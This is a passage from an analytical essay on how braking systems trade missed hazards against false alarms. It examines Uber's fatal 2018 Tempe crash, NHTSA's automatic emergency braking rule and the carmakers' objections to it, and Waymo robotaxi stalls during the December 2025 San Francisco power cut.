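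Uber told investigators it feared that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The worry was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a needless stop, but they show that people behind the car were also at risk. The NTSB accepted that briefly withholding a planned action may be reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, which it found had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The fear of false alarms is a weaker reason for that rule, because by then the software had spent a second checking the hazard.

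Press reports suggest that Uber also wanted a smoother ride. SiliconANGLE reported that Uber counted hard braking as a "bad experience" in its internal figures. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two anonymous sources at Uber who said the company had made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also mentions an internal goal of carrying paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. A New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018) says the Arizona team wanted to take Uber's new chief executive on a ride without human intervention. These accounts are weaker evidence than the NTSB's, and the reported change in sensitivity differs from action suppression. If these accounts are right, the conflict was partly between function and safety. The test cars had carried no passengers since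 November 2017, so on the night of the crash a needless stop would have jolted only the operator, unless another car was close behind.

### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have done

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) when suppression began, 40.5 mph when it ended and 39.0 mph at impact, because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. If its speed changed evenly between those readings, it covered about 22.3 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. With a constant deceleration of 7 m/s² over that distance, its speed on reaching Herzberg would have been

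$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 17 mph. A car at 17 mph has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

This estimate assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, which Uber's jerk limit did not allow. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and the car would have reached her before then.

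| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², reached instantly | 17 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 9 m/s², reached instantly | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

The 35 mph figure falls to a little over 30 mph if the braking adds to the slowing already under way. Either way, removing the one-second delay alone would have made only a modest difference. Most of the possible benefit depended on the jerk limit, which has received much less attention than action suppression. The last row uses the deceleration that Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. In practice, a brake build-up of about a fifth of a second would have used up the 1.6 metres, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at very low speed.

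The table also leaves out Herzberg's movement. She was already slightly past the middle of the car's front end when it hit her. With instant braking at 7 m/s², the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, so it might have struck her a glancing blow or missed her altogether.

### The operator as a substitute for the brakes

With an operator in the driver's seat, Uber could set the software to make few needless stops and rely on the operator to deal with the dangers that the software missed or did not brake for. This did not remove the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms, because safety then depended on how often the operator was watching the road, which Uber rarely checked.

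The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look, 26.5 seconds, came one lap earlier on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The final look began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

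The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car's alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for an operator who had not already seen her to respond.

People are bad at this kind of monitoring, especially when failures are rare. The NTSB cites research on air traffic controllers, flight crews and industrial operators that found *automation complacency*, a decline in attention when people supervise a machine that seldom fails. As Uber improved its software, therefore, its operators probably became less likely to catch the remaining errors. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. If a designer had assumed that operators would look away 1% of the time, the 34% recorded on this trip would have made the danger about 34 times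 as great as expected. One trip doesn't show how attentive Uber's other operators were, but the company had some warning. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second operator, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler and removed the second operator, which let it run more test cars. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber did this despite some employees' safety concerns. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The driver in Tempe also had no colleague beside her who might have noticed Herzberg or objected to the phone.

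### Volvo's braking system

The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The radars in the two companies' systems used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake controller had no way to give one system's commands priority over the other's. Leaving Volvo's system on might also have added false alarms, since automatic braking in production cars sometimes activates when there is no hazard.

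Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the variations, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, however, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

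By December 2018, Uber had resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. It could have delayed testing on public roads until it had done this work. The NTSB found that, in the meantime, Uber had removed one layer of protection without fully replacing it.

### Who the NTSB held responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website critical of the investigation,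 criticizes the list for leaving out the driving software. The criticism is fair, although the NTSB's separate findings cover both the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path and its design, which held back braking when a crash was unavoidable.

Uber's test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety but had no experience in safety management. Employees instead had a list of company values, including "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*. The NTSB's account of action suppression includes no estimate of how many false alarms the delay would prevent or how often an operator would fail to step in. Unlike the ACAS X team, which tuned its cost function in simulation, Uber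 tested its value judgement on public roads without needing outside approval.

Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or describe its safety measures as long as someone was in the car. The state set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it met only twice and that one of its representatives said the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments, and that Arizona have experts review applications before testing. The NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*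 gives no closing date for either NHTSA recommendation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had phased out action suppression, first shortening the delay and checking the effect. The car would now brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it, and the jerk limit was four times as high, at 20 m/s³. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and took into account that people might cross away from crosswalks. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, says that Uber had planned some of these technical and operational changes before the crash.

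When Uber ran the crash data through the new software, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. Better tracking may have reduced the original conflict, since software that identifies objects more reliably has less need for a delay. But Uber had also given up much of the car's function for safety, and was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. Its result therefore does not show how often the new software would have braked needlessly at the old speed. Uber later sold the unit, and by April 2025 it was offering rides in Waymo's driverless cars (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

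### The criminal cases

The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because the office had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a one-page letter that does not explain why (Polk, 2019). The County Attorney returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately.

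Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television, saying she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while a show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data did not support this. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had relied on her to do this when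 it programmed the car to hold back braking.

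## The US automatic braking rule, 2023 to 2026

In May 2024 NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, adopted a rule requiring automatic braking on all new cars and light trucks in the United States from September 2029. In track tests, the vehicles must brake by themselves in time to avoid another vehicle or a pedestrian. Carmakers objected that cars tuned to pass would also brake when there was no danger, and that drivers behind would run into them. Neither they nor NHTSA had data on how much more often that would happen. NHTSA kept the rule, but in November 2026 it proposed to delay it by two years and asked for the missing data.

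### What the rule requires

An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, or has braked too gently. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make such systems standard, and about 90% of the new cars and light trucks built in 2022 had one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, arranged the promise with NHTSA. The promise set a low standard for the systems. According to the IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, which started at 12 and 25 mph.

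Most deaths and injuries happen in crashes at more than 25 mph. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write a binding standard for automatic braking, and NHTSA, part of the department, proposed one in June 2023. It received more than 1,000 comments and published the final version, FMVSS No. 127, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA chose not to leave the matter to the market partly because pedestrian braking protects people outside the car, so buyers might be slow to ask for it.

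The main requirements are these:

- The brakes must work automatically at speeds from about 6 to 90 mph when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead, and from about 6 to 45 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian.
- In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the target, which is either a dummy vehicle or a dummy pedestrian. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.
- The car must pass two tests for false activation.
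- Carmakers may not fit a switch whose sole purpose is to turn the system off, except for police use. A control with another purpose may turn it off as a side effect, such as a towing mode.

*Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) describes the two false-activation tests. The car drives over a steel trench plate in one and between two parked vehicles in the other, and must not brake for either. NHTSA chose these situations because it thought they were the most common of their kind and known problems for existing systems. The tests can catch a known fault but cannot measure how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary driving.

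The rule sets no threshold for braking. In its November response to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) explained that they may decide when the brakes come on, and that its testers check only whether the car touches the target. But the tests encourage carmakers to lower the threshold, because a car fails if it touches the target once, and the rule doesn't limit the number of runs. Carmakers asked for a pass mark such as five clean runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, saying that older brake tests allow several runs because human test drivers vary, whereas no human works the brakes in these tests. If a car avoids the target on 95% of runs, each independent of the others, it would meet the proposed pass mark more than 99% of the time but would have only about a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. A carmaker that wants to be sure of passing therefore needs a margin, and one way to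 get it is to make the car brake earlier, on weaker evidence.

The rule also bans an off switch, so drivers will not be able to remove a pedestrian's protection to spare themselves needless stops. They will have to accept whatever false alarms the carmaker's settings produce. Airlines, by contrast, can switch off collision commands that they find a nuisance on parallel runways.

### What NHTSA expected it to achieve

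Rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks killed 1,798 people in the United States in 2019 and injured 574,000. Crashes of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians that year. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. It put the cost at about $354 million a year in 2020 dollars. About $282 million was for better software in every car, and the rest was for adding radar as a second sensor in the 5% of cars that would not otherwise have the hardware.

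The threshold formula uses only the ratio between two losses, but NHTSA needed dollar values because it had to compare deaths and injuries with the price of software and radars. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.6 million, and NHTSA converts injuries into money as well. With these values, the rule would bring benefits of $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion over the lifetimes of the cars built in one year, depending on how heavily NHTSA discounted later years. That is 17 to 21 times the cost. If injuries are counted as fractions of a death, the rule would cost $550,000 to $680,000 per life saved, so its benefits would exceed its cost even if the department valued a life at a tenth of its usual figure.

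### The carmakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, led the opposition, and Toyota and Volkswagen sent their own petitions. Honda, Nissan, Stellantis and the parts maker Bosch also thought NHTSA was being too strict, according to Boigon, although Bosch supported having a rule. They argued that cars would have to brake earlier to avoid every contact at high speed, which would cause more false alarms and rear-end crashes.

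A car braking from speed $v$ with a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle ahead, the car must therefore start braking at least $v/2a$ seconds before it would otherwise hit. The table assumes a deceleration of 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
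| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 7 metres | 0.6 seconds before impact |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 27 metres | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| 62 mph (100 km/h) | 43 metres | 1.5 seconds before impact |

To avoid a collision, a car travelling at 50 mph has to predict it twice as far ahead as one travelling at 25 mph, and a lot can change in the extra time. Toyota pointed out that no system can know what the driver in front intends to do, and Volkswagen noted that a pedestrian may change course and avoid the collision unaided. The car therefore has to act while the probability of a collision in the threshold formula is still fairly low. Honda and Bosch added that current sensors have trouble making out objects at the distances required.

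The Alliance also simulated one of the tests in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, like the child behind the parked van. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. A car with the one-second delay of Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed this test. The Alliance argued that no human driver following behind could react so quickly, and that a rear-end crash would probably result.

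This simulation is better evidence of how bad a sudden stop can be than of how often cars will stop needlessly. The test involves a real pedestrian, so the car is right to stop even if another car then hits it from behind. The Alliance showed a conflict between the pedestrian's safety and that of the people in the two cars. To show that false alarms would increase, it also needed evidence that a car quick enough to pass the test would brake for pedestrians who weren't there. That is plausible, because a third of a second leaves little time to check, but the simulation did not test it.

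Slower driving would ease the conflict, since a braking system doesn't have to predict as far ahead in a slower car. In *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), Streetsblog USA criticised NHTSA for leaving out technology that prompts speeding drivers to slow down, which European law already required in new cars. The article also quoted the League of American Bicyclists, which welcomed the proposal but complained that NHTSA had again left cyclists out of its safety tests.

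### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA called the carmakers' fears largely speculative. The carmakers had supplied no data on how likely or how large an increase in false braking might be, and the agency knew of no source for such data. In its economic analysis, it therefore assumed that false braking would stay as common as it is in today's cars. NHTSA accepted that dropping this assumption would lower the estimated benefits. But those benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so the agency thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

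A rough calculation supports this. The rule's net benefit is at least $5.8 billion for each year's cars, which equals the value of about 500 lives at $11.6 million each. The rule would be worse than no rule only if new false alarms did more harm than that. If all of that harm were deaths, it would be more than a quarter of the 1,798 deaths in all rear-end crashes in 2019. It seems unlikely that carmakers would sell cars that braked so badly, or that drivers would tolerate them.

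However, the carmakers wanted a weaker rule, with lower test speeds or some contact allowed, rather than no rule, so the fair comparison is between that and the rule NHTSA chose. A ratio for the whole rule cannot show that its strictest parts are worth having, because those parts bring only some of the benefits and, if the carmakers are right, most of the extra false alarms.

The assumption of a constant false-alarm rate is also weaker than it looks. NHTSA credited the new systems with saving lives by detecting dangers that current ones miss, but assumed they would raise false alarms at the same rate. That is possible if the detectors themselves become better at telling real dangers from false ones. But NHTSA expected 95% of cars to need only new software, and the easiest change for a programmer to make is to lower the threshold for braking, which adds needless stops. The Alliance raised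 a related objection, that NHTSA was calling the technology mature while also claiming large benefits from replacing it.

NHTSA also made arguments it could not quantify. Most new cars already brake automatically, so it expected better versions to do little additional harm. It believed that well-designed systems would not brake falsely at all, although it acknowledged that existing ones do. It also noted that its estimates left out possible benefits as well as harms, including fewer collisions with animals and other vulnerable road users, and less congestion. It said the carmakers were giving weight only to the unmeasured effects that supported their case. This last argument is a good one, because an analyst who adds a guess for extra rear-end crashes should also add one for the cyclists whom the cars will avoid hitting.

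The agency wrote that some of its decisions rested on imperfect data and were "inherently judgmental or predictive in part". It also said that the law requires it to acknowledge uncertainty, explain the evidence and connect its choice rationally to the facts, but not to eliminate the uncertainty.

With no data on false braking, the outcome depended on who had to supply them. The Alliance said NHTSA should have tried to quantify the risk, while NHTSA said the petitioners had failed to show there was one. By requiring proof from those who predicted harm, NHTSA in effect made a judgement about inductive risk, that wrongly weakening the rule would be worse than wrongly keeping it strict. One practical reason to put the burden on carmakers is that they design the systems and can find out more easily than the agency how a stricter setting behaves.

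### Recalls and the airbag comparison

If false braking becomes a problem, NHTSA plans to treat it as a safety defect, so the manufacturer would have to recall and repair the cars. Boigon reported in August 2024 that the agency had opened 12 investigations into automatic braking since 2014, seven of them still open, and that there had been 28 recalls involving systems that prevent forward collisions. One of the open investigations concerned braking problems in 3 million Hondas, with 50 reported injuries.

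NHTSA argued that false alarms arise in too many different circumstances for a fixed test to cover, so it is better to investigate each case individually. It also did not accept that carmakers deserve leniency when their efforts to pass the tests cause false braking, because the law requires them to fix every unreasonable safety risk, whatever its cause. A carmaker will therefore fail the tests if it sets the braking threshold too high, and may face a recall if it sets it too low. Avoiding both problems requires a better detector, and NHTSA said openly that it meant to force improvements in the technology.

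The Alliance thought relying on recalls was neither sufficient nor fair, and compared false braking to the injuries from early airbags. Those airbags inflated with a fixed force, strong enough to hurt some of the people they were meant to protect. NHTSA eventually changed the standard to require more advanced airbags, and did not treat the older ones as defective. The Alliance reasoned that a regulator should change a standard that itself causes harm.

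NHTSA replied that the early airbags were dangerous because they worked as the standard required. To pass, they had to inflate so fast that the force could injure people. The braking rule does not require a car to brake on an empty road. In the agency's view, false braking is an engineering failure, more like the airbag inflators that ruptured and sprayed debris because their makers had used poor engineering to meet a demanding standard.

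Which comparison fits depends on how good detectors can become. With any given detector, missing fewer pedestrians means braking needlessly more often, so some false alarms are unavoidable if a car is to pass the test, just as the force of early airbags was. This supports the Alliance's position. But airbag makers could not avoid that force with the technology of the time, whereas a better camera or radar can reduce both missed pedestrians and needless braking. If such sensors are affordable by the deadline, a car that still brakes at shadows is defective in the ordinary sense. The underlying disagreement was therefore about how fast the technology would improve.

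Whichever side is right about that, investigators usually need complaints or crashes before they can act on a recall, so some people will already have been hurt. Recalls also work better for a defect in one model than for a small rise in needless stops across every model, which would be hard to notice and would not be any one company's fault.

### Allowing contact at up to 10 km/h

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to let cars pass if they touched the target at no more than 10 km/h (6 mph). The agency worked out what this would mean for pedestrians. It started from data on the chance of injury at each impact speed. Even at 0 to 5 mph, a pedestrian has a 75% chance of a minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of something serious or worse. NHTSA then applied these risks to the pedestrian collisions that the rule would otherwise prevent. Each year, it estimated, the weaker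 standard would lead to

- 2,192 more minor injuries,
- 31 more moderate injuries,
- 3 more serious injuries, and
- 1 more death.

NHTSA valued this loss at $179.1 million a year. If the death counts for about $11.6 million, the injuries account for the other $167 million or so, an average of about $75,000 each. Most of the loss therefore comes from injuries to people who would survive, and most of those people would have minor injuries. NHTSA defended counting minor injuries because small changes in risk add up over a very large number of crashes, and because an injury classed as minor, such as whiplash, can have long-term effects. It added that $179.1 million is more than the entire benefit of many safety rules. But the loss is only 4.9% of the benefit the agency expected from pedestrian braking, so the weaker standard would have kept about 95% of that benefit.

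NHTSA was confident that allowing contact between vehicles would reduce safety, but it could not say by how much. Its data gave implausible results at low speeds because so few people are badly hurt in those crashes.

The agency also gave a second reason, that hitting a person with a vehicle is "unacceptable at any speed under any conditions". On that principle, the monetary value of the injuries is irrelevant, and the answer would be the same if it were $1 million instead of $179.1 million. A decision based on monetary value, however, could allow some low-speed contact if preventing it caused enough harm elsewhere. At $11.6 million a life, extra false braking that did harm equivalent to about 15 deaths a year would cancel out the $179.1 million. NHTSA had no data that could rule out harm of that size, which is far smaller than the equivalent of 500 or so deaths needed to make the whole rule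 not worth adopting.

Both reasons led to the same decision, so NHTSA didn't have to say which one governed. The choice between them would matter if good data on false braking arrived, because someone relying on the calculation would have to redo it, while someone relying on the principle could ignore the data. The principle also protects only one of the people at risk. It doesn't cover a passenger in a car that runs into the back of a braking one, who may be hurt just as badly but hasn't been struck directly by a vehicle.

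Toyota and Volkswagen argued that NHTSA did not follow its own principle, because the rule lets automatic braking stay inactive at 10 km/h and below. The agency answered that a car already braking for a pedestrian is in a different situation from one moving slowly through a car park. At very low speeds drivers have more time to brake for themselves, systems struggle in tight spaces, and some vehicles need to push things. No system it tested worked below 5 km/h. These are sensible practical reasons, but they mean that NHTSA in effect treats hitting a pedestrian as unacceptable only where it thinks carmakers can prevent it at reasonable cost, which is a weaker principle than the one it stated.

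The change would probably have done little about false alarms anyway. A car that may still be moving at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) on contact can start braking later by a distance of

$$\frac{v_c^2}{2a} = \frac{2.8^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 0.43 \text{ metres},$$

where $v_c$ is the permitted contact speed. At 40 mph a car covers 0.43 metres in about 0.02 seconds, which is too short for its software to learn much more about what is ahead. The allowance would mainly have helped cars that narrowly failed. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests, for example, touched the target in three of the tests with a braking vehicle ahead, at about 5 km/h or less. It would not even have covered the variation that the Alliance described, of 2.5 to 3 metres in stopping distance between hot and cold days on the same track. NHTSA was therefore on firm ground when it said nobody had shown that a 10 km/h allowance would reduce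 false braking. Lower test speeds would have made a much larger difference, since they shorten the time over which the car has to predict.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

NHTSA's reply of November 2024 clarified some details but kept the main requirements. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called it "a disastrous decision" (quoted in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) identifies the rule but gives no arguments against it.

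Three days later the incoming Trump administration told agencies to review rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA delayed the effective date of its November changes but kept the 2029 deadline for carmakers (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025). In February 2025 the Department of Transportation asked the court to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the rule. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed. The case was still on hold in April 2026, as Harris and colleagues report, so no judge had ruled on whether NHTSA was entitled to proceed without data on false braking. By then the department had told the court that it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to comply.

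NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would give most carmakers until September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small manufacturers until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although the title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final. The public has 60 days to comment from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register.

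The agency's main reason is that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models indicated that cars still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA wants to give carmakers time to make their systems reliable enough for drivers to trust. It is also asking for data on false braking, the dangers of unexpected braking and whether the requirements are practicable. Carmakers raised largely the same questions in 2024, when the agency called their worries speculative.

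In 2024 NHTSA had good reason to be optimistic. One car in its 2023 tests had avoided contact in nearly every scenario, even though it was not designed to meet the rule and cost less than the average new car. In an IIHS test at 43 mph with a stationary vehicle ahead, the share of models that avoided contact on every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. But the Alliance had warned that one car's success on most runs did not show that every car could succeed on every run. The preliminary results for 2025 models support that warning. They give much weaker support to its prediction about false alarms, because a car that fails to stop for a dummy in the dark has missed a real hazard rather than braked when there was none.

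Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and safety organisations, points out that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking to avoid crashes. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since a system could satisfy the voluntary promise by slowing a car from 25 to 15 mph. The argument about driverless cars is stronger, although their makers can fit more expensive sensors than buyers of ordinary cars would pay for.

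By NHTSA's own 2024 estimates, two years without the rule would mean about 724 more deaths and 48,600 more injuries. These figures are upper limits, because NHTSA expected many models to comply early and because a deadline that carmakers cannot meet would not save all of those lives. The delay therefore does more harm if carmakers could have met the original date than if the technology isn't ready.

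The request for data could make the next decision better informed. Carmakers could run their current settings and stricter ones on the same recordings of ordinary driving and count the needless stops, as the ACAS X engineers did when they replayed real encounters between aircraft. This would give NHTSA the trade-off curve it lacked in 2024. The agency would still have to decide how many rear-end injuries to accept for each pedestrian saved, and whether preventing any number of those injuries could justify letting a car hit someone at walking pace.

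## Waymo's robotaxis: caution against keeping traffic moving

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,500 driverless taxis in US cities. They have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. For years they were so cautious that they held up traffic. In 2025 Waymo said it had been making them more assertive. That December, one or more of its stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Other Waymo cars have driven past school buses while children were getting on or off.

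### Why a cautious car causes trouble

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program a driverless car to stop and request help from a remote worker when its software can't determine what to do. Stopping protects anyone the car might have hit, but it also blocks a lane, strands the passengers and holds up everyone behind. On an empty street this does almost no harm, but if the car blocks an ambulance, a patient could die. Too much caution can therefore protect one person while endangering another. The threshold formula reflects this only if the designers include harm to the people behind the car in $L_{\text{false}}$.

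According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, San Francisco's transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic in the months before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in the city in August 2023.

### "Confidently assertive" driving

In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

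Ludwick's example was a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so the car breaks a rule whether it goes round the truck or waits. A human driver would go round, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Going round adds some risk for oncoming drivers, while waiting delays the people behind. If the car has a clear view of the other lane, the added risk is small and going round seems the better choice. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymo for trips downtown, after one of its cars sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle, but that she now uses it there without trouble.

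The truck is an easy case, because the car cannot obey both rules. Bindley also describes incidents in which the rules did not conflict. Police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn past a sign forbidding it, and another changed lanes without signalling. A man on a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front end. These are anecdotes, and some of the incidents may have been software errors rather than a deliberate driving style. Ludwick would not comment on particular violations. The pedestrian's story still shows that a more assertive car can burden people who gain nothing from the passenger's quicker trip.

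### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it does not move until someone answers.

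Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the service. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had little trouble at first, but at about 5 pm their requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of nearly two per car. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

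A modest rise in requests can cause long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car.) At 35 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

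A rule that works for one uncertain car can therefore fail when hundreds are uncertain for the same reason. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and is now adapting it to a larger fleet. A needless request delayed a car by a few seconds when the fleet was small, but during the power cut it took minutes and blocked the road. $L_{\text{false}}$ had risen, although nobody had changed their view of how bad a collision was. Koopman called the stalls an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

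Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, so that it can respond sooner, and a way to mark a district as having no power. When a traffic light looks dark, it may be off, or the car may have failed to detect that it is lit. If the district is marked as having no power, the light is much more likely to be off, and the car can proceed without confirmation. This better evidence allows the cars to cause fewer delays without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

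The city's account of the harm is more serious than the company's. Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, and that it could not speculate about the workers' experience of the outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at an earlier conference acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

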